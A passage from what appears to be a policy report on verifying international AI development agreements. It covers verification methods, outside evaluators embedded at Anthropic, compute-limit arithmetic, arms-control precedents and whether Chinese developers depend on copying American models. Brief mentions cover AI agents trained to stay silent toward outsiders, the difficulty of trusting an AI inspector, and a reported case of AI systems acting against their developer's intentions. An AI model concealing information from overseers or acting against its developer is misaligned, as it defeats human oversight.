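| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected log of the code it runs | Some versions are already common, but inspectors may not trust the manufacturer, and insecure chips might need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the reported work | Some could be added to existing chips; the strongest versions need new hardware |
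| Power meters and other sensors | Readings give the total amount of work, while repeated samples test the reported part | Could be added to existing data centres, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up; effectiveness uncertain |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Has precedents; depends on how well people lie |
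| National intelligence | Each state spies on the others | Exists already, but other countries find it hard to check the results |

Several methods together would miss far fewer violations than one, provided they don't fail for the same reason. Six independent methods that each miss half of all violations would together miss one in 64. But the three that rely on people are not fully independent, because a state that can silence its engineers weakens all of them.

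*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. It argues that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it. The paper finds a plausible answer to every practical problem it identifies, but its authors expect that states could get around the technical methods until research has advanced a good deal. It had not been formally peer-reviewed and relied on existing literature, 18 interviews and the authors' own analysis, so its optimism about eventual success rests on informed judgement rather than tests.

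A year later the technology was still immature. IFP estimated in 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide were working on it, even by some optimistic measures. One obstacle is the cost of equipment. A single modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good cluster for building prototypes can cost tens of millions. IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry to provide the hardware and build a pilot data centre that outsiders can verify. It also proposes a competition in which teams make mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected. This would be a better test than a demonstration by the inventors, because a real cheat will look for weaknesses the inventors didn't consider.

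IFP thinks that if governments wanted a reliable agreement before tools for checking compliance exist, they would probably have to resort to large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. With the tools, an agreement could be less severe, because governments could tell permitted work from forbidden work and leave the permitted work alone.

### Evaluators inside the company

The most advanced trials of 2026 relied on people to do the checking. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the access included the models' raw chains of thought, the text they produce while working through a problem. The four rivals thus let the same outside organization see material they would not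 show each other.

Ordinary outside testing is much narrower. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) tested it remotely over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, which METR then approved. METR stated that the tests were not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, though readers can easily mistake such an evaluation for an inspection.

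Embedded evaluators see much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive the access Amodei promised in September. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

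METR is the only organisation at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access for evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval.

The terms changed quickly. As late as 20 October, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report under the old arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing.

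The embedded team is too new to have much of a record. The best indication of what such access can achieve is an 11-week investigation that METR finished at the end of October. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said the investigation was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and began earlier. The investigators interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

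METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI use in research, though with great uncertainty. The measurements favour tasks that are easy to score, so they may exaggerate the improvement. METR gave little weight to more dramatic evidence, such as informal polls in which staff estimated that the newest model made them 12 times as productive.

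METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports findings that no satellite could have detected. The public can't check them, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The report discloses the removals and quotes the company's explanation that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but it leaves rivals and foreign governments having to trust METR's judgement. An international inspectorate would face the same problem unless each side's own experts could see the evidence.

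METR has shown that it will contradict a company that gives it access. In May METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could not settle that question even with extensive access, so a treaty that required a pause at such a threshold would need to define it precisely enough for an inspector to say whether a model had crossed it.

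Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He says Anthropic's own comparison with bank supervision counts against the company, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and have decades of established procedure. Six people with employee-level access also receive as many documents as employees do, and some will go unread. This objection is strong if the team is supposed to notice anything that goes wrong, but weaker if it has a specific question to answer, such as whether the company ran a required test before it began using a model.

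Evaluators also become targets for theft, since they learn several companies' secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Whistleblowers could expose a violation that no instrument is set up to detect. If 500 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will report it is 99%, compared with only 18% if 20 people know. These chances depend heavily on how safe people feel. California's frontier AI law protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger, and a bill in Congress would extend such protection nationally. An engineer on a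 military project in an authoritarian country has no comparable protection, so Baker and colleagues discuss ways to shield whistleblowers from their own governments.

Automation could weaken this method. If AI agents do most of the work on a project, fewer people need to know about it, and developers can train agents not to talk to outsiders.

Intelligence agencies can act without the other side's consent, so they are useful before any treaty exists. But a government that accuses another on secret evidence may be unable to publish the evidence without exposing its source, which leaves third countries to decide whom to believe.

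### How long a compute limit keeps its meaning

A limit on training compute is the easiest rule to check from a distance, but it is indirect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses compute as a proxy because safety science cannot yet support the ideal rule, under which an international body might approve each project based on a safety case. Compute becomes a worse proxy as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less of it.

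If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and governments set the limit at 10²⁵, they leave a tenfold margin. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of k each year, a margin of M lasts ln M ÷ ln k years. Scher and colleagues put k at about three in their draft treaty, which would make the tenfold margin last about 2.1 years. If progress were faster and k were six, it would last about 1.3 years.

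| Margin below the dangerous level | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

After that, a developer can train the dangerous model without breaking the rule. Setting a lower limit at the start delays that point by only 25 months for each factor of ten at the slower rate, and by 15 months at the faster one.

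Governments could instead lower the limit every year, but then they would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. This is how many H100s a developer would need to reach the falling limit in 90 days:

| Time since the agreement | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 1 year | 1,070 | 540 |
| 2 years | 360 | 90 |
| 3 years | 120 | 15 |

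Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. The limit starts within that range, but after one year it is close to falling below the range at the slower rate and is well below it at the faster rate. After three years of sixfold annual improvement, inspectors would be looking for 15 chips that use about as much electricity as seven kettles. The real number would be even smaller, because newer chips each do more work.

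A compute limit can therefore provide a few years' delay, which may be worthwhile if governments use the time to develop direct tests of what models can do. The limit would stay effective for longer under a treaty that also restricted research into more efficient training, as Scher and colleagues propose, but compliance with that restriction would be far harder to check. A fixed limit remains useful against dangers that appear only in the largest models, but not against an ability that stays dangerous however many people already have it, such as skill in designing a virus.

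### Progress that leaves less to see

The table also assumes that a model's ability comes from one large training run. Pretraining fits this assumption fairly well, because thousands of chips work on the same model and exchange data constantly. But much of the work in reinforcement learning looks like a model serving customers, because many copies of the model attempt tasks separately and only their results have to be combined. A developer can also improve a finished model without another training run, by giving it better tools or more time to reason.

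AI-run research spreads the work even further, across thousands of small experiments and the agents that design them. METR was confident that Anthropic's speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An inspector who counted only chips and training runs would have seen compute grow at its usual rate while capabilities grew about twice as fast as before. If better methods account for the difference, the compute needed for a given capability is probably also falling faster at Anthropic than before, which would make any compute limit outdated sooner.

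Testing the finished models may not fill the gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

AI-run research still needs hardware. A company running 10,000 AI researchers needs many chips, and inspectors could measure what share of its computing power goes to internal research rather than to customers. They would need meters or people inside the data centre. IFP also describes AI inspectors, trusted models that would examine a rival's confidential records, report only whether it had kept the agreement, and then have their memory wiped. Both sides would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the inspector, which would be difficult with an AI agent after the Hugging Face incident.

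### Two arms-control treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is an encouraging precedent because rivals with thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other agreed to host each other's embedded inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each side declared its missiles and bases, and the other sent inspectors to check the declarations and watch the destruction. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and monitored what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The two sides agreed to this factory monitoring because a permitted Soviet missile closely resembled a banned one.

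The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Tens of thousands of people had worked on it, so the calculation above, which implies that a secret shared by 500 people is almost impossible to keep,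 is far too optimistic for a closed state.

Large data centres and chip factories resemble the missiles and factories covered by the INF Treaty. They are few, expensive and visible from above, and they can be guarded at the gate. Algorithms and weights are more like germs, because a small team can work with them in an ordinary building and anyone with a sample can make more. Like biology, AI research also has a dual-use problem. A fermenter can produce vaccine or anthrax, and a cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

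The comparison with the INF Treaty is weak even for chips. The treaty eliminated a whole class of missile, so a single one found after the deadline would have proved a violation. Under most AI proposals, countries keep their chips and promise to use them only in certain ways, so inspectors who find a chip must still check how it is used. The IAEA's work is closer to this kind of inspection, because it checks that countries don't divert nuclear technology from permitted uses to weapons. For this reason, Krawec (2026) studies the agency's methods one by one in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. Uranium is easier for inspectors in one respect, however, because the amount needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, while the number of chips needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

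Inspections under the INF Treaty stopped in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and after five years of argument the Americans withdrew. Verification had convinced the United States that Russia was cheating, but the treaty offered no remedy except leaving. American officials also complained of a problem that better inspection would not have solved, which was that China had never joined the treaty and had spent those years building hundreds of the missiles that the other two had given up.

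## Developers outside the agreement

Capable developers that an AI agreement doesn't bind would pose the same problem for it that China posed for the INF Treaty.

Which developers are outsiders depends on the agreement, though people often talk as if they were simply the Chinese companies. Zhipu, which is Chinese, signed the Seoul commitments, while Amazon and Microsoft stayed out of the White House accord and are no more bound by it than DeepSeek is. Every American developer is outside China's own AI Safety Commitments. A developer's location still matters, because it determines which government can bring it into an agreement.

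### Companies, states and downloaders

Among the Chinese companies, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are large technology firms that can fund AI from their other businesses, while DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot are start-ups. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Any of them could sign an agreement if their government allowed it. They also compete with each other, so if DeepSeek alone agreed to slow down, ByteDance would be a competitor outside the agreement.

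A state programme, in which a government or its army trains models or directs companies to do so, would be harder to bring into the agreement because it has no customers to lose and doesn't need to publish anything. The Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, has documented published work on distilling stronger models by researchers linked to China's army and defence industry. This is evidence of military interest in other developers' models, but not of a secret frontier programme.

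A government could also pool its companies' chips in one national project. But several American technology companies each have more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Even a pooled Chinese project would therefore start with fewer advanced chips than any one of those American companies has. China can't quickly make up the difference at home because, according to Epoch AI, American controls on chip-making equipment make large-scale production costly, and the software that runs on Chinese chips is unreliable.

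Developers in allied countries, such as Mistral in France, are outside the White House accord but worry people in Washington much less. They have also been further from the frontier. In Epoch AI's data, Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about the same as a model Anthropic had released the previous October. These developers' governments could join a treaty, though a limit on frontier training would stop the companies from catching up.

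Anyone who downloads open weights is also outside the agreement. A rule about training doesn't affect someone who only adapts a finished model. If Moonshot signed an agreement, everyone with a copy of its Kimi K3 model would still have it. These users make misuse harder to prevent, but they can't overtake the leaders in the race to build the most capable model, because they depend on what others release.

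### "If we slow down, they win"

The most common argument against slowing down is about China. David Sacks, in a remark that 80,000 Hours quotes, said the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." The argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders are close behind.
2. They won't slow down if the leaders do.
3. Their speed doesn't depend on the leaders' speed.
4. An outsider's lead would be worse than the dangers of a faster race.

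The first three imply that an outsider would overtake the leaders if they slowed down for long enough. Without the fourth, this wouldn't be a reason to keep racing.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023 every model with the top score has been American, and the best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The gap is the time since an American model first reached the same score. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 144.6 in December 2025, about seven and a half months after OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April.

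The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for DeepSeek-V3.2 is 141 to 147, or six points. Epoch AI also equates an eight-point gap between open-weight and closed models with four months. At that rate, the range for this one model covers about three months of progress.

Other estimates cover different models and abilities. NDTV reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire described a joint assessment of Kimi K3 by the American and British governments.

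| Comparison | Gap | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and best US models since 2023 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Leading Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models, 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 | NDTV |
| Kimi K3 and US models, in cyberattack and defence | About 6 months | Council on Foreign Relations |

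The four-month figure for open-weight models covers only 2026, while the seven-month average for Chinese models includes earlier years when the gap was sometimes much wider. The difference doesn't mean that open-weight models are ahead of Chinese ones, since the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3, is Chinese.

Stanford University's AI Index found a much smaller gap, with the best Chinese model trailing the best American one by only 2.7% in March 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). The models scored 1,464 and 1,503 on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The starting point of Arena's scale is arbitrary, so a percentage difference means little. A difference of 39 points means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), notes that voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to its much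 cheaper version, GPT-5 mini, by the same margin. Those two models are about six points apart on Epoch AI's index, or roughly three months of progress. A gap that looks negligible on Arena can therefore be quite large on harder tests.

Kimi K3 also shows how a Chinese model can seem to have caught up when it is new. Moonshot launched it in July 2026, seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol, and claimed it was comparable to the best American models. It ranked third in the world that month in an index by the firm Artificial Analysis but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI, China Closes the Technology* (2026).

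Comparisons of released models also understate the American lead, because US companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds two months to the lead for this reason, though the figure is its author's personal estimate. The lead may also have grown in the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate of up to nine months, after the US made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American developers made their models harder to copy.

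Whether a lead of seven to nine months is small depends on how fast models are improving. One common measure is the length of the software tasks a model can complete, counted in hours of skilled human work. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reports that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks more than three times as long, which could be decisive in a cyberattack but unimportant to a factory. The lead is comfortable compared with the pauses companies have actually taken, which lasted days or weeks, but short compared with the year or two that Amodei wants.

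### Whether Beijing would slow down

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about it. Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026) reports that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China regulates AI strictly at home under its cybersecurity law. But Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian report that draws on Bloomberg, says Chinese leaders consider this separate from outside limits on development, which they don't want to accept.

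The ministry's answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei wanted developers to slow down but also wanted the US to keep restricting chip sales to China so that China would stay behind. Few governments would accept such an offer. The Los Angeles Times article quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who said that Beijing has an obvious question about what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington limits its access to computing power. Nobody has yet offered China a deal in which both countries slow down on equal terms, and Trump has said that the US won't slow down either.

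Some senior Chinese officials worry about AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in September that called for faster work on a system for managing AI's security risks. He warned that hostile groups could use AI to spread political rumours with fake video, attack computer systems or undermine the country's ideology, and named Claude and GPT as tools that could help people find and exploit software weaknesses. These are mainly dangers to the state from people who misuse AI. They give a government good reason to control what companies release to the public, but they don't require anyone to train models more slowly.

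The people in China who worry most about losing control of AI have their own organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They launched it in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit and describe it as China's counterpart to the American and British safety institutes. Its leading figures are well connected and include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister; Andrew Yao, the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

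*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. It found that the association is a network of existing institutions rather than a new agency. Its address is at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. Its main job is to represent China abroad. It doesn't test frontier models itself, but some of its members do, and they check such things as whether a model will help someone make dangerous chemicals. The quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

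Singer and colleagues think the government supports the association mostly because it wants a part in international discussions, and that economic growth remains its priority. They also cite a speech by Xi which suggests that the association may be influencing his thinking. They were writing only four months after the launch, so they could say little about results. The association is useful for an agreement because it helps foreign experts find Chinese experts who share their concerns, but it has no power to slow down a Chinese developer.

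Chinese leaders may also care less about the frontier than Americans assume. Kyle Chan, writing for Brookings, argues that they are more interested in efficient models and in getting industry to use AI than in being first to build a machine that matches humans at everything. If so, a limit on the largest training runs would be a smaller sacrifice for them than for the US, and they might accept it in return for modest concessions. But a country that isn't racing for the frontier also has no reason to slow its current work.

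China would therefore probably continue developing AI at its current pace if only American companies slowed down. Its response to a mutual limit is unknown.

### How much Chinese progress depends on American progress

The phrase "they win" implies that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed whatever American developers did. This is the weakest part of the argument, because much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from fast-following, meaning all the ways a developer gains from being behind a leader.

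The most discussed way is distillation, in which a follower trains its own model on the answers that the leader's model has learned to give. This lets the follower skip much of the search involved in reinforcement learning and similar techniques, where most of a model's attempts fail. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for these techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic found in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

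ChinaTalk compares following the leading developer to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another. A developer that waits a few months can buy training data and practice tasks for much less than the leader paid, and it knows which ideas work before it spends money on them. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies produced similar models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Developers can also learn from rivals' former employees or from spies.

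IFP has made the best-known estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese developers catch up, and ChinaTalk describes its steps. The leading US developers have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with computing power in the past, this should put the US developers about 13 months ahead. The observed gap is only about half that, and IFP estimated that distillation could explain about 6.5 months of the difference.

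Each further improvement in a model requires multiplying the computing power, so it makes sense to count in doublings. Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings, so if that is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is then like gaining two doublings, or having four times as many chips, which is how 80,000 Hours describes the benefit of distillation.

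The estimate is sensitive to the ratio of computing power. Ho uses a ratio of about ten to one. Just Security cites an analysis by the US Federal Reserve from October 2025, in which the US had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14%, or 5.3 to one. The table shows what happens to IFP's result if everything else stays the same:

| US computing power compared with China's | Lead expected from computing power alone | Left for fast-following to explain, if the real gap is 6.5 months |
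|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 10 to 1 | 10.8 months | 4.3 months |
| 5.3 to 1 | 7.8 months | 1.3 months |

At the lowest ratio, one can explain China's position almost entirely without copying. That ratio compares whole countries, including chips that nobody uses to develop frontier models, so IFP's comparison of leading developers is more relevant. But much of the result depends on how one counts chips, and nobody has a full count of those that Chinese companies smuggle or rent.

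Direct evidence about distillation is thin too. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained smaller models on the output of its R1 model. On one mathematics test, this had the same effect as increasing the computing power for basic training by a factor of a hundred or more. On a test of graduate-level science, it was equivalent to only a several-fold increase. Ho infers that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power by a factor of several but doesn't close it, which fits IFP's factor of four. He also points out that distillation gets harder as the model being trained gets smaller, and that a developer still has to do its own reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well on unfamiliar problems.

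The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* notes that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025. The institute thinks a regular cycle of copying and release explains this better than independent work would. Ho's simpler explanation is that the difference in computing power hasn't changed much either, which alone would keep the gap steady.

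Chinese officials reject the accusation behind these arguments. The commerce ministry says that many AI companies use distillation and that the US wants a monopoly. Chinese developers disagree about how useful distillation is. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, forbade his AI staff to distill other companies' models. He reportedly wanted to avoid trouble with Washington. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he also thought that copying Claude could at best help ByteDance keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead.

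Chinese companies also differ in how much they depend on American models. Interconnected, a technology blog, argues that independent start-ups distill because they lack good data, whereas a company like ByteDance can use data from its own products. If American progress slowed, the start-ups would lose the most, and the strongest remaining Chinese competitor would be a company that had never relied much on copying. A national average may therefore overstate how much China's best developer would slow down.

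### Slower training and later releases

ChinaTalk's analysis covers two things the US could do. The first is to limit what developers put into their models, for example by capping computing power or restricting how they use AI to automate AI research. The author expects this to reduce the American lead but not eliminate it.

IFP's figures make it possible to check this roughly for a cap on computing power. Suppose American developers gave up half of theirs while China's stayed the same. They would lose one doubling, worth 3.25 months. The remaining lead depends on whether copying gives a follower a fixed benefit or one that shrinks as the leader gets closer:

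| US computing power kept | Lead from computing power alone | Remaining lead if copying always recovers 6.5 months | Remaining lead if copying recovers half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

The two sides would take some time to settle at these leads. The US would stay ahead in either case after a cut of half, but might not after a cut of three-quarters, so ChinaTalk's confidence seems justified only for moderate limits. China will also probably add computing power, since its companies keep buying and building chips.

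The second possibility is that developers keep training as before but hold each finished model back for longer. If US companies waited six extra months before release, Chinese developers would have to copy models that were six months older. ChinaTalk expects the true gap between US and Chinese models to stay about the same or widen. The gap customers see would shrink, because Chinese companies would still release their newest models.

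Delaying releases would work less well if Chinese developers had already lost most of their ability to distill. Anthropic says its recent defences cut the data these developers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around the defences. A delay also doesn't stop ideas from spreading through research papers and job changes. Every leading American company would have to take part, because Chinese developers could copy any new model that one of them released on time. An American company outside the agreement could therefore do as much damage to it as a Chinese one.

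Release delays are not really pacing in any case, because capability would continue to grow inside the companies.

### A worked example of catching up

If a leading developer slows down, a follower catches up sooner when its progress doesn't depend on the leader's. Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that the leader is seven months ahead and slows to half speed. An independent follower continues at full speed, gains half a month every month, and catches up after 14 months. If half of the follower's progress depends on the leader's, that part also halves, and the follower's overall speed drops to 75%. It then gains only a quarter of a month every month and takes 28 months to catch up.

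In general, if the lead is L months, the leader moves at a fraction v of its normal speed and a share d of the follower's progress depends on the leader's, the follower catches up after L ÷ ((1 − v)(1 − d)) months. For a lead of seven months, this gives:

| Leader's speed | Independent follower | Follower that depends on the leader for half its progress |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 28 months | 56 months |
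| Half | 14 months | 28 months |
| Stopped | 7 months | 14 months |

The leader's speed affects how long the slowdown can last, but not the total time gained. If the leader works at half speed for 14 months, it does seven months' worth of work and so gains seven months. If it stops completely, it also gains seven months before the independent follower catches up. With the half-dependent follower, the gain is 14 months in every row.

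Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead. This is correct if the follower's progress doesn't depend on the leader's, but his own company, Anthropic, says that Chinese developers have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation. If half of their progress depends on American work, a seven-month lead allows a 14-month slowdown, and the extra year that Amodei considers so valuable would be possible without China's agreement.

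The half-dependent case is right if copying always recovers half of the gap, however large, but IFP's estimate doesn't show that it does. If copying is instead worth a fixed seven months, the follower catches up after the leader has spent 14 months at half speed. It then has nothing better to copy, so it can't move ahead until its own work has made up the other seven months, 28 months after the slowdown began. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier who can sometimes move faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

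The example can also be used to work out when any developer would first build a dangerous model. Suppose that model is 12 months of normal progress beyond the leader's best model today, and therefore 19 months beyond the follower's. If nobody slows down, the leader builds it in 12 months. If the leader slows to half speed and the follower is independent, the follower builds it first, after 19 months. If the follower is half-dependent, the leader still builds it first, after 24 months, and the follower does so about a month later. Slowing down delays the first dangerous model in both cases, but it changes who builds it first only if the follower is independent.

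Developers don't advance at constant speeds, and the largest uncertainty is AI research done by AI systems. A leader that limits this research, as Amodei proposes, gives up the advantage most likely to widen its lead. An outsider that reached the same level could begin to improve its models without a leader to copy. Copying may help it reach that level, because ChinaTalk finds that Chinese developers seem to have copied the most in programming, the skill that AI research needs most.

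However, a leader can speed up again if it sees the follower getting close. This makes a slowdown less risky than the table suggests, provided the leader notices in time. If a Chinese company or a state programme stopped releasing its best models, American companies could lose track of how close it was.

### Whether an outsider's lead would be worse

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei gives two reasons why a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He argues that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run risks of misaligned AI that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if those projects avoided the risks, he argues, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones.

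The first reason is hard to accept as Amodei states it, since the most serious known case of AI systems acting against their developer's intentions happened at OpenAI, and his own company has had incidents too. But his argument only requires American companies to be more careful than a leading Chinese developer would be, and there is some support for this. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese developers tend to rush their models out, and Anthropic complains that they have released models close to the frontier without protection against misuse.

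Stefan Bauschard, who writes on education and AI, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the military argument incomplete. One country can lead in test scores while another leads in cyberattacks, robotics or manufacturing. Building drones takes factories, minerals, engineers and trained units, which a better model doesn't supply, and China is strong in several of these. He thinks a lead matters only when it gives one side a specific ability that the other can't counter, such as breaking into weapons systems the other can't defend.

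This criticism is fair for a lead of a few months in general ability. It is less convincing if AI research soon becomes automated, because a small lead could then quickly grow into a large one in almost everything. Bauschard replies that if AI becomes so powerful that factories and armies no longer matter much, it isn't clear why Amodei assumes that the Chinese government, or any other, would still control it.

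Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would hold American developers back too little to decide the race. The post equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, longer than IFP's figures imply. It predicts that China will accept being behind in models and try to win by using AI faster in manufacturing and weapons. In that case, slowing frontier training would hardly affect the contest China is trying to win. This argument applies to safety tests and modest delays, but not to Amodei's limits on recursive self-improvement, which could hold developers back much more.

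Few people explicitly weigh the two dangers against each other. Suppose slowing down reduces the chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points and raises the chance of an outsider taking the lead by 20. Racing is the better choice only if the outsider's lead would be more than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. On these numbers, someone who fears human extinction will probably slow down, while someone who thinks AI accidents will be damaging but limited, and that a Chinese lead could end democracy, will race.

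Which developer stays outside the agreement matters a great deal. Few Americans would accept a higher risk of catastrophe to keep Mistral from taking the lead. Even in China's case, Amodei's argument concerns a government that would use AI against other countries, so a Chinese company that sells programming tools is dangerous mainly if the government can take over its models.

Racing also carries a risk of conflict, even without accidents, because a larger American lead would give China more reason to act against it. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research division of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Chinese leaders might act if they believed American companies were close to building AI that matches humans. They could move against Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, or try to disrupt American AI projects before the US advantage became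 permanent.

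## Bringing outsiders in, or managing without them

An agreement on AI can work without some developers, provided those developers can't build dangerous models on their own. Governments that want an agreement therefore need to know which outsiders they have to recruit and what they can do about any that refuse.

### The smallest sufficient coalition

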